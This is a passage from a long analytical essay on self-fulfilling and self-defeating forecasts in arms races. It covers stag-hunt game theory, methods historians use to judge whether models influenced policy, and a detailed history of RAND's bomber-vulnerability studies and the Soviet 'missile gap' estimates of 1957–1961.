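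| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let *p* again be the probability A assigns to B restraining. Restraint is then worth 4*p* to A and racing is worth 2 + *p*, so restraint is at least as good as racing when *p* is at least 2/3.

Suppose both governments start with *p* at 0.75. Restraint has an expected payoff of 3 and racing 2.75, so both restrain and get 4. Then someone publishes a report on the coming race, both governments read it, and *p* falls to 0.6. Restraint now has an expected payoff of 2.4 and racing 2.6, so both race and get 2, which makes the report's forecast look accurate.

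The report brought about a race without convincing anyone that one was likely. At 0.6, each government still thinks that its rival will probably show restraint, but that probability is now too low to justify its own restraint. The report was also inaccurate as a forecast, since it left readers thinking there was a 40 per cent chance that the rival would race when the rival was certain to.

This race is also much easier to start than to stop. A fall in *p* of a little over 8 percentage points was enough to start it. Once each side has seen the other race and expects it to continue, *p* is close to 0, and a reassuring report would have to raise it by about 67 points to stop the race.

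Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", and compares them to players in a game like this one. Trackers make prophecies self-fulfilling, and a crowd of them with different thresholds can easily produce an S-shaped R. He calls people who do the opposite, such as drivers who avoid the road they expect others to take, "hermits". They make prophecies self-defeating. On his analysis, if everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, her public forecast can be correct even where no private forecast could have been. A report on an arms race therefore affects a government that matches its rivals very differently from one that backs down when it expects them to push ahead.

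Forecasters with good track records may not protect the two governments. Kakade and Foster, in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, studied players who repeatedly choose their best moves in response to a public forecast, where the forecaster's method keeps the forecasts in line with what happens over time. The forecasts are frequently close to some equilibrium of the game. But mutual racing is also an equilibrium, so a forecaster who has correctly predicted racing every year may have been helping to keep it going. The result also concerns play over many rounds, and a nuclear war would not be repeated many times.

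If the payoff for racing against a restrained rival rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* for every possible *p*. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, so publication can influence readers' choices only by changing how they see the payoffs.

It can do that in a stag hunt too. Call the payoff for racing against a restrained rival T. Restraint is A's best choice when

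p ≥ 2 / (6 − T),

as long as T is no more than 4. The threshold is 2/3 when T is 3, 0.8 when T is 3.5, and 1 when T is 4. So a government with *p* at 0.75 will start racing if a report persuades it that T is 3.5 and not 3, even if the report doesn't mention the rival's plans. An author who merely describes how much the winner stands to gain could have this effect. An author who shows that winning is worth less than people think could do the reverse, though if T falls from 5 to 3 each side still needs enough confidence in the other before it will restrain.

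### What to measure

These results show what a report could do, but they depend on numbers that have to be found empirically, such as how many of the players read it. One reader is enough to start a race if the rival can see what that reader does. But if only A reads the report and then races in secret, B may go on restraining itself for years.

A forecast's effect also depends on how far it moves its readers' beliefs. Suppose the report puts the chance that B will restrain at 0.3, and that A's new belief is a weighted average of that number and its old belief. If A started at 0.75, it will race once it gives the report a weight of more than about 19 per cent. If A started at 0.95, the weight must be more than about 44 per cent. The same report can therefore be more dangerous in a tense year than in a calm one. Measurements of real forecasts don't suggest that we should assume large effects.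 A review cited by Rochberg, which covered research on election polls and early broadcasts of results, found no evidence of a large net effect on elections but could not rule out small ones.

The payoffs are the hardest to measure, because they are what officials think they stand to gain or lose, and the officials' behaviour doesn't reveal this. A government that races may be in a prisoner's dilemma, or it may be in a stag hunt and expect its rival to race. Its budget could look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, a historian needs to know what officials thought their rival would do, and whether they would have held back if they had trusted it to do the same.

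## How to tell whether a model influenced a decision

Officials rarely write down which ideas changed their minds, and those who do may be mistaken. Historians therefore have to rely mostly on indirect evidence to tell whether a model influenced a decision. Five tests are useful for both a missile programme in 1960 and an AI policy today.

| Test | Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Did the model reach the decision-makers, directly or through their staff? | It didn't influence them. |
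| **Timing** | Did it reach them before they decided? | It may have helped them defend the decision, but it didn't cause it. |
| **Specific content** | Does the decision contain something particular to the model, and not just its vocabulary? | It may have influenced them, but this is harder to show. |
| **Counterfactual** | Would they have decided otherwise without it? | They may have used it, but it made no difference. |
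| **Fit** | Did the world then match the model better than before? | The model was not Barnesian, though it may still have been influential. |

The first four tests establish influence, which MacKenzie calls effective performativity. The fifth establishes Barnesian performativity, but only for a model that has already passed the others.

A president can have access to a model without having read the paper. Presidents mostly choose among options that their staff have written up, so what the staff had read often matters more. Some of them will have learned a model as students and forgotten where it came from.

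Suppose a theorist's model implies that a government needs exactly 240 protected missiles. If the government announces that it will "strengthen deterrence", it could have got that idea from anyone. If it orders 240 missiles when its navy had asked for 400, that is much stronger evidence that the model influenced the decision. But this test favours narrow technical work. A general idea, such as that an enemy will always find the best reply, may affect far more decisions without producing a number that can be traced to it.

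The counterfactual test, whether officials would have made the same decision without the model, is the hardest. Researchers usually check what officials planned before they learned of the model and who else was pressing for the same decision. If the navy, Congress and the manufacturer all already wanted 240 missiles, officials would probably have chosen that number without the theorist.

### Process tracing

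Process tracing is a method for judging what caused an outcome in a single case. The historian lists the steps by which the suspected cause would have produced the outcome and looks for the evidence each step should have left. Evidence supports influence if it is more likely to exist when the model influenced the decision than when it didn't.

Bayes' theorem shows how much it should count:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the model had influence ÷ its probability if not).

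Suppose a historian initially sees a 20 per cent chance (odds of 1 to 4) that the theorist influenced the missile order. She then finds a speech in which the defence minister echoes one of the theorist's phrases. She puts the probability of such a speech at 0.8 if the theorist had influence and 0.4 if not, because politicians pick up fashionable phrases. The speech is twice as likely if the theorist had influence, so the odds double to 1 to 2, or about 33 per cent.

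Suppose she instead finds a private memo, written before the decision, that adopts the figure of 240. Most influential models are never mentioned in such a memo, so its probability is 0.3 even if the theorist had influence. If he had none, its probability is 0.03, because someone else would have had to arrive at the same number. The ratio is 10, so the odds of influence become 10 to 4 and the probability of influence rises from 20 to 71 per cent. If she has both documents, it rises to 83 per cent, provided they are independent. If one aide wrote both after reading a magazine article, the second document adds much less.

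If she establishes that there was no such memo, the probability falls only from 20 to 15 per cent, because she hardly expected one. If she establishes that the minister never used the phrase, it falls to 8 per cent. If the archive has released only a third of its memos and she finds no such memo among them, it falls only to 18.5 per cent.

She also has to count the searches that found no match. If she searches the files on 30 decisions that the theorist didn't influence, and each decision's files have an independent 3 per cent chance of containing a coincidental match, she has a 60 per cent chance of finding at least one. A book that presented only that match would look very convincing, even though the theorist had influenced none of the decisions.

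The probabilities in these examples are judgements, and historians can disagree about them even when they agree about every document. A historian who thinks the figure of 240 was already circulating in the navy might give the memo a 0.2 chance of existing without the theorist, which reduces the 71 per cent to 27. The arithmetic doesn't settle the dispute, but it shows that the historians should look in the navy's papers.

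### Archives, memoirs and careers

Archives are the best source for timing, since most official documents have dates. But nuclear decisions are among the most secret a government makes. Gavin says declassified documents have become easier to get, but piecing together the histories of several countries is still a monumental task. He also notes that officials often wrote about nuclear weapons in colourless euphemisms. This makes it harder to find content specific to one model, because very bland wording is compatible with almost any model.

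Interviews and memoirs can describe arguments that nobody wrote down, but the people giving these accounts have a stake in how they look. The historian Bruce Kuklick gives examples in *Blind Oracles* (2006), a book about American intellectuals and war. Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, later blamed the failure in Vietnam on a lack of "social knowledge". As Origins' review of the book points out, nobody could have solved a problem of that kind, so the explanation was convenient for McNamara.

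Interviewers can have interests too. The political scientist Richard Neustadt, who had advised Kennedy, used interviews with participants to reconstruct policy crises. He then went to Harvard to run a new public policy programme backed by Kennedy family money. Robert Heineman, reviewing Kuklick's book for the Independent Institute, reports Kuklick's view that neither Neustadt nor his colleagues were inclined to criticise Kennedy's presidency.

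Another approach is to follow analysts into government. There is plenty of movement to follow. Avey, Entringer Garcia Blanes and colleagues (2023), in *TRIP Policymaker Survey 2022 Report*, found that 38 per cent of the current and former American officials who answered had also held university posts, and 29 per cent had held posts at think tanks or private foundations. (But 62 per cent had worked in the private sector, so by this measure business has a better claim to influence than scholarship.)

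The National Interest's *Don't Worship at the Altar of Andrew Marshall* uses a version of this method for Marshall, a RAND analyst who later ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment for four decades. It accepts his protégés' work as a sensible proxy for his influence. But a mentor may choose people who already agree with him, and a minister may hire an analyst for recommending what the minister already wants. An analyst's career is therefore good evidence of access to decision-makers, but little evidence of whether they would have decided differently without the analyst's advice.

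Counting citations is faster than archival research and can cover thousands of policy documents, but only public ones, where officials have most reason to cite respectable authorities for decisions they have already made. The documents that matter more are often secret. In *2011 Policymaker Survey* (Avey and Desch, 2013), 66 per cent of the senior American officials surveyed rated classified reports as a very important source of information for their jobs, while 18 per cent said the same of academic books and articles.

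### Asking officials

That survey is the best-known attempt to ask officials directly about academic research. Avey and Desch tried to contact 915 people who had held national security posts under George H. W. Bush, Bill Clinton or George W. Bush, and 234 completed the survey. Nearly all of them knew the theory of mutual assured destruction, which the survey described as the claim that conflict becomes less likely when two countries can each retaliate after a first strike. Of those who answered the next question, 56 per cent said the theory influenced their work.

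Only 4 per cent of officials called formal models very useful to policymakers, compared with 54 per cent for historical case studies and 66 per cent for area studies. One official listed Schelling's work on deterrence as "fundamental", while another wrote that "lots of game theory is of questionable relevance". A third praised Schelling specifically for game theory and systems analysis, so although some officials may have valued his prose and ignored his payoff tables, not all did.

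Avey and Desch also asked officials how social science arguments related to their work. Only 13 per cent said the arguments applied directly, while 69 per cent said they provided intellectual background and 19 per cent said they helped to provide a common language. If these officials are right about themselves, the specific-content test will usually miss the most common kind of influence.

LSE's *What do policymakers want* (2014) quotes Avey and Desch's conclusion that the gap between what scholars aspire to and what policymakers need is widest at the top of government, and tends to be wider for more educated officials. The blogger takes this to mean that people who know more about a subject believe experts less. Avey and Desch suggest, more mildly, that people who know advanced techniques also know the limits of those techniques.

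There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on these numbers. The true share saying that mutual assured destruction had influence could be anywhere from 13 to 90 per cent, depending on what the people who didn't answer that question would have said. People who like research are probably more willing to fill in a researcher's questionnaire. The response rate has also fallen, and in 2022 only 291 of 3,579 officials answered. Good Authority's *Measuring what policymakers want from academics* adds that most respondents to the first survey were fairly senior people from the Defense Department, although officials often take up scholarship at junior level.

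The main problem is that these officials served after 1988. Most of them learned about deterrence decades after RAND's theorists wrote about it, when it was already part of an official's education. We therefore can't infer from their answers what officials thought in 1960.

### A trial with Brazilian mayors

Researchers can test the counterfactual properly by giving research to some decision-makers, chosen at random, and not to others. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues did this in *How Research Affects Policy* (2021) with 1,818 Brazilian mayors who were going to a convention in late 2016. They invited 881 mayors to a 45-minute session on studies of reminder letters, which get more people to pay their taxes on time, and did not invite the other 937.

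Of the invited mayors, 37.9 per cent came. The researchers compared everyone they had invited with everyone they hadn't, then adjusted for how many had attended. Comparing the mayors who came with those who stayed away would have been misleading, because those who came may have been keener on reform. Interviewers who didn't know which group a town was in telephoned its officials 15 to 24 months later.

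In the uninvited group, 31.7 per cent of answers reported that the town used reminders. The mayor's attendance raised the probability of this answer by 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3. That is a large effect for a 45-minute talk, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 21 points, so the true effect could be very small.

If the mayors who attended the briefing would otherwise have used reminders at the same rate as the uninvited group, then about 42 per cent of them used reminders, and three quarters of those would have done so anyway. A historian studying one of those reminder-using towns would find that the mayor heard the research before acting and then did exactly what it recommended. If she credited the briefing, she would usually be wrong. Evidence of access, timing and specific content therefore can't replace the counterfactual test.

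Hjort and colleagues chose a policy that was cheap, easy and not obviously controversial, and they warn that changing a mayor's mind may matter less when a policy is expensive, difficult or controversial. They also can't rule out that a recommendation without studies behind it would have worked as well. Nuclear forces are expensive and controversial, and nobody can randomly assign deterrence theory to some presidents and not others, so the trial mostly shows that research can influence elected leaders under favourable conditions.

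In a separate experiment, the same researchers measured beliefs by asking 764 municipal officials to estimate the effect of a programme for young children, then showing some of them the result of a study. On average these officials moved about a third of the way from their own estimate towards the study's, although roughly a quarter didn't move at all. In the stag hunt example, a government that gave the gloomy report a weight of one third would start racing if it had been 75 per cent confident in its rival, but not if it had been 95 per cent. The comparison is only suggestive, because the officials gave their new estimates within minutes and were not thinking about an enemy.

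### The sceptics

Kuklick argues in *Blind Oracles* that most of the theorists mattered much less than they supposed. According to the University of Pennsylvania's summary of the book, many of them provided "at best, a rationale for policies adopted for political reasons". President Eisenhower had little use for RAND's ideas. The Air Force, which paid for RAND, generally ignored its suggestions in the 1950s unless they justified a bigger budget.

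Theorists had much more access to government after 1961, when many of them took jobs in the Kennedy administration and McNamara adopted much of RAND's approach. But Kuklick argues that they often supplied theories for what the government was already doing. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, scholars from Harvard and RAND hurried to describe the outcome as a triumph of rational analysis. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who had advised Kennedy during the crisis, put it down to "plain dumb luck". Kuklick estimates that as the war in Vietnam deepened, each prevailing theory lasted about a year.

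A model's influence is hard to establish when officials can choose among many theories, because they will usually find one that supports what they already want to do. Its language will then appear in their speeches and its numbers in their memos, perhaps even before the formal decision.

Suppose that before the historian finds the private memo, there is a 20 per cent chance that the theorist influenced the order, a 20 per cent chance that officials had already made their choice and wanted a justification, and a 60 per cent chance that his model played no part. Officials who want a justification are as likely to copy his number as officials who were persuaded by it, so the memo has a 30 per cent chance of existing in each of the first two cases. In the third, it has a 3 per cent chance. Once she finds it, influence and justification each have a probability of about 43 per cent. The memo is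 still good evidence that somebody used the model, but it doesn't show whether the model made a difference. For that she needs evidence of what officials wanted before they saw the model, such as an early draft of the order with a different number.

Reviewers were mostly sympathetic to Kuklick. Heineman thought Kuklick had destroyed long-standing beliefs about the importance of academic thought in policymaking. Publishers Weekly's review of *Blind Oracles* found less that was new, and said his account of the main doctrines "underlines rather than upends" the traditional view. The review in Origins called the discussions of theory slow in places, but said the detail was worthwhile because Kuklick kept connecting the theories to political events.

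According to the Origins review, Kuklick holds that Kennedy's advisers misread the Cuban crisis as a victory for gradual escalation and then applied the same approach in Vietnam. If they did, a theory influenced a major decision, with disastrous results. Kuklick also doesn't want governments to give up on experts, which he says would "leave decisions to habit, authority, or chance". His evidence therefore supports the claim that theorists lacked special wisdom better than the claim that their theories had no effects.

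A rationale for one group's decision can still influence another group's. Suppose the Air Force already wants more bombers and uses a RAND study to ask for them. The study may have persuaded enough members of Congress to fund them. If it did, it passes the counterfactual test for Congress but not for the Air Force. So a historian needs to apply the tests separately to each group that had to agree.

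Gavin's scepticism is about method. He argues that people have merged three histories: what governments did with nuclear weapons, what intellectuals thought about them, and how international politics developed. He says relations between the superpowers began to improve before the arms control treaties of 1972, and that the improvement had deeper causes. In the merged history, relations improved after strategists had worked out the logic of arms control and governments had signed the treaties. Historians still dispute how much theorists contributed to the treaty that limited missile defences.

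He also compares deterrence theory with what happened, which is a rough version of the fit test. If nuclear weapons guarantee a country's security, every advanced state should want them, yet fewer than ten have them. If both superpowers could retaliate after any attack, weapons designed to win a nuclear war were pointless, yet the United States kept buying expensive counterforce systems. American war plans also often differed from public doctrine. These mismatches count against Barnesian performativity, at least for American policy, but they don't rule out influence on particular decisions.

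Gavin thinks the theory got its main prediction right, since great powers have largely stopped fighting wars of conquest. He finds it hard to imagine that nuclear deterrence didn't play the central role. But nuclear weapons could frighten governments that had never heard of deterrence theory, so even if the weapons caused the long peace, that isn't evidence that the theorists influenced anyone.

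## Worst-case vulnerability analysis and the missile gap

Worst-case analysis means planning against the most an opponent could do rather than what it will probably do. RAND began applying it to American bombers in 1951. By 1957 American intelligence was forecasting hundreds of Soviet missiles, but very few existed by the dates forecast. In the 1960s the United States built a very large missile force. The causal links between these events are not equally strong.

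### Counting the bombers that survive

The air base study by Wohlstetter and colleagues (R-266) began with questions from the Air Force's headquarters staff. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the long-range bombers, had planned to keep most of them on 30 bases in the United States and move them in wartime to about 70 bases overseas. The analysts compared four systems: operating from advanced overseas bases, operating from overseas bases farther back, and flying from the United States with refuelling either in the air or on the ground overseas. For each system, they estimated how much the bombers could still destroy for the system's cost if the Soviet Union attacked them while they were trying to carry out their mission.

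Bombers based overseas were too easy to destroy on the ground. Refuelling in the air kept bombers safer, but cost so much that the force would have lost much of its striking power. Refuelling on the ground overseas came out best, because each bomber would spend little of its time there.

Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) made SAC's bombers harder to protect because they could reach one superpower from the other with almost no warning. In *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) calculated that about 150 ICBMs could destroy more than 80 per cent of the bombers.

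A simplified calculation shows how such numbers arise. Suppose SAC has 50 bases with 30 bombers on each. Each Soviet missile has an 80 per cent chance of working and, if it works, a 50 per cent chance of destroying its target base, so its overall chance of destroying the base is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A base targeted by *n* missiles survives with probability 0.6ⁿ, which is about 0.047 for six missiles. So 300 missiles, six per base, would destroy about 95 per cent of the force and leave about 70 of the 1,500 bombers.

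We can use the same calculation to compare remedies. If SAC doubles the number of bases, the attacker needs 600 missiles. If SAC instead builds shelters that cut the chance of destruction from 50 per cent to 10, each missile's overall chance of success falls to 0.08, and the attacker needs 36 per base, or 1,800 in total. If SAC pays for the shelters by giving up a fifth of its bombers, it has only 1,200, but about 730 of them survive an attack by 300 missiles, compared with 70 before.

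Wohlstetter and Hoffman made a comparison of this kind and favoured shelters. As a test, they assumed a Soviet missile budget equal to three years' spending on SAC's medium bombers, enough for a salvo of roughly 300. Moderately strong shelters limited the expected losses to 30 per cent, and a much stronger design, which nobody yet knew how to build, limited them to about 2 per cent. They based the figure of 300 missiles on the assumed budget, not on evidence that anyone was building them.

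RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), known as R-290, extended this work to a hypothetical attack in 1961 with 250 missiles, of which somewhat less than half worked. Each missile that reached its target area had about a 40 per cent chance of damaging the aircraft parked there, and the attack damaged about 70 per cent of the bombers and tankers. The simplified calculation gives nearly the same result. SAC expected to have 55 bases by then, so about two working missiles would reach each base and damage about two thirds of the aircraft.

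The analysts had a serious reason to plan against a clever and daring enemy. They recalled that in November 1941 American officers had discounted a Japanese attack because it seemed too hazardous for Japan. The Japanese had been debating whether the odds at Pearl Harbor were 60 to 40 or 40 to 60, mostly thought them unfavourable, and attacked anyway.

R-290's remedies were also fairly modest. RAND recommended some fifty measures, including better warning, faster take-off and shelters, which would cost about 5 per cent of planned spending on SAC and its defence. The analysts said they had not studied how many bombers the country needed, and that matching Soviet numbers was "in the strict sense, irrelevant" to deterrence. They warned that exaggerated estimates of Soviet strength could be used to justify copying it.

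### From "300 would be enough" to "they will build 300"

The sum above gives the number of missiles a successful attack would take. To turn that into a forecast, you need to add four assumptions that don't follow from the arithmetic: that Soviet leaders want to make such an attack, have done a similar sum, can afford the missiles, and would accept retaliation by the 70 bombers that survive.

RAND's analysts did not always distinguish capability from intention. Wohlstetter and Hoffman wrote that unless the Russians were desperate or bungling, "they will attack if and only if" they could be highly confident of destroying most of SAC. The "only if" is a reasonable claim about deterrence. But the "if" means that Soviet leaders would attack whenever they had that confidence, which is a claim about what they wanted, and the paper contains no evidence for it.

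A forecaster who derives Soviet plans from Soviet requirements also gets a strange result when the United States protects itself. In the example, shelters raise the requirement from 300 missiles to 1,800. If the forecast simply follows the requirement, building shelters makes the predicted threat six times as large. (A more sensible forecaster might conclude that the Soviet Union would give up.)

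Even before they were counting missiles, intelligence officers estimated Soviet forces from what they thought an attack would require. A chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan, reprinted in Bird and Bird's CIA collection *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, explains how they arrived at a figure of 500 Soviet bombers. In the mid-1950s, Air Force intelligence assumed that the Soviet Union meant to attack a long list of American targets, which American studies suggested would take about that many bombers. Estimates of factory space and production rates seemed to confirm the number. CIA economists then read the tail numbers on Soviet bombers and concluded that the factory was making them in batches of five, not ten.

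That should have cast doubt on the assumption about Soviet aims. But in October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and analysts could now suppose it had decided to build missiles instead. In November the National Intelligence Estimate projected up to 500 operational Soviet ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. According to Kaplan, Air Force intelligence had essentially changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the number.

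The Gaither Report reached President Eisenhower the same month. H. Rowan Gaither, who sat on RAND's board, was the first chairman of the committee that wrote it. The committee warned that SAC might soon be almost completely vulnerable to Soviet missiles, a diagnosis close to RAND's. It also urged the government to raise its initial plans from 80 ICBMs to 600, whereas R-290 had offered no advice on the size of the force.

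Something similar happened to *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, in which Wohlstetter put the argument to the public. RAND's 1958 version opened with the complaint that the shock of Sputnik had faded, leaving little more than a slight increase in the production of bombers and missiles. In February 1959 *Air Force Magazine* used RAND's argument to claim that deterrent strength must be "overwhelming — not marginal". An airman who wanted a bigger force could easily agree with Wohlstetter's article and ignore its objection to merely matching Soviet weapons.

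### What went into the 1960 forecast

The United States Intelligence Board's estimate of 9 February 1960, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, is the clearest test of whether calculations of what the Soviet Union needed became predictions of what it would have. The board, which brought together the heads of the intelligence agencies, said in the foreword that its judgement rested partly on calculations of how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would need for various purposes. The number needed for a successful first strike therefore did enter the forecast.

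But the board did not simply adopt its vulnerability calculation as its forecast. It calculated that 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 would give the Soviet Union a very high assurance of severely damaging SAC's air bases and the unprotected American missile sites. Most members did not expect the Soviet Union to build that many, because it would still face retaliation from bombers in the air, some protected missiles, aircraft carriers and submarines, and there was no sign of the crash programme it would need. They forecast 140 to 200, enough for what they called a substantial deterrent and pre-emptive attack capability. As a CIA history reprinted by Bird and Bird notes, the low and high forecasts were also tied to the output of one factory and two factories respectively.

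The head of Air Force intelligence dissented. He believed that the Soviet Union was aiming for "decisive military superiority", and he reasoned much more directly than the majority did from what this would require. Yet his figure for mid-1961, 185 missiles, was within the majority's range. He credited Soviet missiles with better performance than the majority did, so in his view the Soviets would need fewer to threaten SAC. His forecasts for later years diverged from the majority's.

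| Soviet ICBMs on launchers | Actual launchers | Air Force's forecast | Board's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mid-1960** | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| **Mid-1961** | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| **Mid-1962** | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| **Mid-1963** | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

Later CIA analysis shows that even the more cautious majority overestimated the mid-1961 force by a factor of at least 35. According to the CIA history, the biggest mistake in the estimates was not knowing that the Soviet Union had decided to deploy very few of its first ICBMs, the SS-6. The missile was huge and used fuel that could not stay in it for long. But the Soviet Union kept testing it and later relied on it for the space programme, which made it look as if it was headed for mass deployment. Reasoning from requirements was one cause of the error, but analysts could have made much the same mistake by watching the tests and estimating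 how many missiles the factories could produce.

The same four launchers would have been almost useless against SAC. If each missile has a 0.4 chance of destroying a base, four missiles destroy an average of 1.6 of the 50 bases in the example. Fifty missiles, one for each base, destroy 40 per cent and leave 900 bombers. The loss rises to 78 per cent with 150 missiles and 92 per cent with 250. Kaplan reports that RAND's analysts thought they were being cautious when they tested attacks with 150 or 250 missiles, because the estimates they had seen predicted 500. After 1958 the CIA stopped giving contractors the national estimates, so most contractors never learned that some agencies had begun to forecast far fewer missiles.

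Because RAND depended on the Air Force for intelligence, the reasoning was circular. Air Force intelligence worked out how many missiles the Soviet Union would need to defeat SAC, and assumed the Soviets would build about that many. RAND then took that number, or a lower one that seemed conservative, and calculated that so many missiles would defeat SAC. The two calculations appeared to support each other, but neither contained any evidence about how many missiles existed.

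### The search for missing missiles

By the summer of 1958 the CIA had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, a former Air Force colonel who worked for the maker of America's Atlas missile, told Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, that the CIA must be missing some, because a country about to deploy hundreds of missiles would have tested more. But the low count was at least as good a reason to think that the forecast of hundreds of missiles was wrong.

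In January 1960 Thomas Gates, Eisenhower's defence secretary, told Congress that there was no missile gap, because intelligence estimates were now based on what the Soviet Union intended to do rather than what it could do. Senators demanded to know why the basis had changed. Dulles replied that the change also reflected better evidence. The choice between the worst case and the probable case had become political, and anyone who preferred the probable case could be accused of hiding a threat.

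The Air Force kept a long list of suspected launch sites. An interagency group examined about 95 places and by April 1960 had confirmed one operational site, the test range at Tyuratam. A National Security Agency analyst who took part in a later, more exhaustive review recalled in *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* that its first report was ready just before the presidential election. He thought a finding that there was no gap could have reached John F. Kennedy around his inauguration. The correction was probably slower than that suggests, since in June 1961 the main official estimate was still 50 to 100 launchers and the Air Force's was at least 120.

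By September the CIA had much better satellite photographs, as well as reports from Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel who called the missile gap a hoax. A new estimate put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25. Four days later the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had promoted the missile gap, revealed its gist in the *Washington Post*. He explained that the old maximum of about 200 launchers would have been just about enough for the Soviet Union to consider a surprise attack, and that the new maximum was far too low for that.

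Alsop's explanation is good evidence of the kind of influence RAND had. He judged the Soviet force by whether it could disarm the United States, not by whether it was bigger than the American force. An official estimate in August 1960 had used a similar measure, calculating when SAC's bases would be in danger under each forecast. RAND's way of thinking helped to explain why a few hundred Soviet missiles mattered so much, though RAND did not invent the number.

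### Boasts, budgets and votes

Other people had many reasons to believe in the gap. On 5 February 1959 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. Bird and Bird's collection shows that CIA analysts studied the Soviet claims that year and accepted as fact that mass production had begun. If Khrushchev wanted the benefits of a large missile force without paying for one, he succeeded for a while, but he also encouraged the Americans to build a large one of their own.

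The armed services also had budgets to protect. A large Soviet missile force was the best argument for a large American one, which the Air Force would run. In August 1960 the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, forecast about 50 Soviet missiles for mid-1961, while the Air Force forecast about 200. Both forecasts were too high, but the difference between them is what you would expect if each service's interests influenced its analysis.

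Democrats needed a case against Eisenhower. Senator Stuart Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force with presidential ambitions, took up Lanphier's claims in 1958, and Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in the 1960 election. Eisenhower was more sceptical, having asked an aide what had happened to the earlier "bomber gap" and learned that many of its assumptions had failed. Spy flights also supported his scepticism, but he couldn't tell his critics about them.

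Khrushchev's boasts, the Air Force's interests and the election could probably have produced the fear of a missile gap without RAND. On Kaplan's account, Wohlstetter made that fear intellectually respectable. Critics of Eisenhower could now talk about a delicate balance instead of having to count missiles or talk about a communist conspiracy.

### A thousand Minutemen

The United States had started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes after Sputnik, so Kennedy inherited a build-up. In March 1961, while official forecasts were still high, he asked Congress to raise the planned number of Polaris missile submarines from 19 to 29, fund more Minuteman ICBMs in underground silos, and double Minuteman production capacity.

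The programme continued after the forecast collapsed in September. The Air Force wanted several thousand ICBMs, but McNamara eventually settled on 1,000 Minutemen. By 1967 these were in place, along with 54 larger Titan missiles and 656 missiles on submarines. He later said that the country would not have needed so many if it had had better information about Soviet plans.

No calculation of surviving forces produced exactly 1,000. In the journalist David Halberstam's account, White House aides told Kennedy that 450 missiles would do the job as well as the 950 McNamara was then requesting. McNamara agreed, but said 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress without being murdered. The story is second-hand and a little too neat, but it fits the timing. If fear of Soviet missiles in 1961 had been the only reason for the build-up, the September estimate should have led to much deeper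 cuts.

Many historians think the Soviet Union sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to offset the American lead. It then built ICBMs very quickly and had more of them than the United States by about 1970. The American build-up may well have encouraged this, but Penkovskiy had warned in 1961 that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles because it could direct its whole economy to the task. It was already testing two new types to replace the SS-6. Some Soviet expansion was therefore coming anyway, and it is uncertain how much larger or faster the American missiles made it.

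### How far RAND's influence reached

The evidence of RAND's influence is strongest for how the Air Force protected its bombers. RAND easily passes the access test, since General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force's chief of staff, asked it to speed up the first study in 1952, and its analysts briefed staff throughout the headquarters. The timing is harder to interpret. RAND finished the first phase of its work in 1953, and by 1954, as Wohlstetter and colleagues acknowledged, the Air Force had already adopted overseas refuelling bases for some of its medium bombers. The study may have led to these changes, or the Air Force may have been moving that way without it.

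The Air Force later dispersed its bombers and experimented with keeping some in the air, measures that R-290 and the Gaither Report had helped to justify. But it consistently refused to put bombers in hardened shelters, which it said might cost $10 billion or more. Kaplan notes that keeping bombers in the air would wear them out and help SAC get new ones sooner, while shelters would protect the bombers it already had. RAND's advice had the most effect where it helped the Air Force ask for more aircraft, so the specific-content test gives a mixed result.

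The forecasts mostly fail the specific-content test. The figure of 500 came from the earlier bomber estimates, while R-290 had used 250 missiles and Wohlstetter and Hoffman 150. The size of the Minuteman force does no better on the test, but its protection does. Wohlstetter and Hoffman had argued in 1954 that shelters would work for missile bases too, and Kaplan gives R-290 and the Gaither Report part of the credit for putting Minuteman in dispersed silos. It remains uncertain whether this would have happened without them, since any engineer might have thought of burying a missile in concrete.

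Whether the analysis was performative depends on which of its claims we compare with the world. The forecast that the Soviet Union would have a large lead by 1961 was false before Kennedy's additional missiles could have made any difference, since there were only four Soviet launchers in mid-1961. The forecast looks counterperformative because the United States responded to it and ended up with the lead, but the response widened a lead that the United States would have had anyway.

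The claim that a surprise attack could disarm the United States is a better candidate for counterperformativity. However accurate it was in 1956, it became much less accurate once submarines were at sea and missiles were in silos, and RAND may have hastened those changes. The Soviet Union did build the hundreds of ICBMs that had been expected, but several years late. That expectation was a self-fulfilling prophecy only if American missiles caused a substantial part of the Soviet build-up, and Penkovskiy's warning suggests they were not the only cause.

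### Wohlstetter's reply and Team B

Wohlstetter rejected the story of an arms race driven by exaggerated fears. In 1974 he compared the Pentagon's forecasts from the 1960s with what the Soviet Union had later deployed, and found that after the missile gap the forecasts had usually been too low. If worst-case thinking controlled American estimates, they should have stayed too high.

This is strong evidence against the claim that the United States always overestimated its rival. It is much weaker evidence that the missile gap did no harm, because underestimating missiles in 1969 doesn't cancel the effects of overestimating them in 1960. The two errors may even be related, since analysts have good reason after an embarrassing overestimate to demand more evidence before predicting the next build-up.

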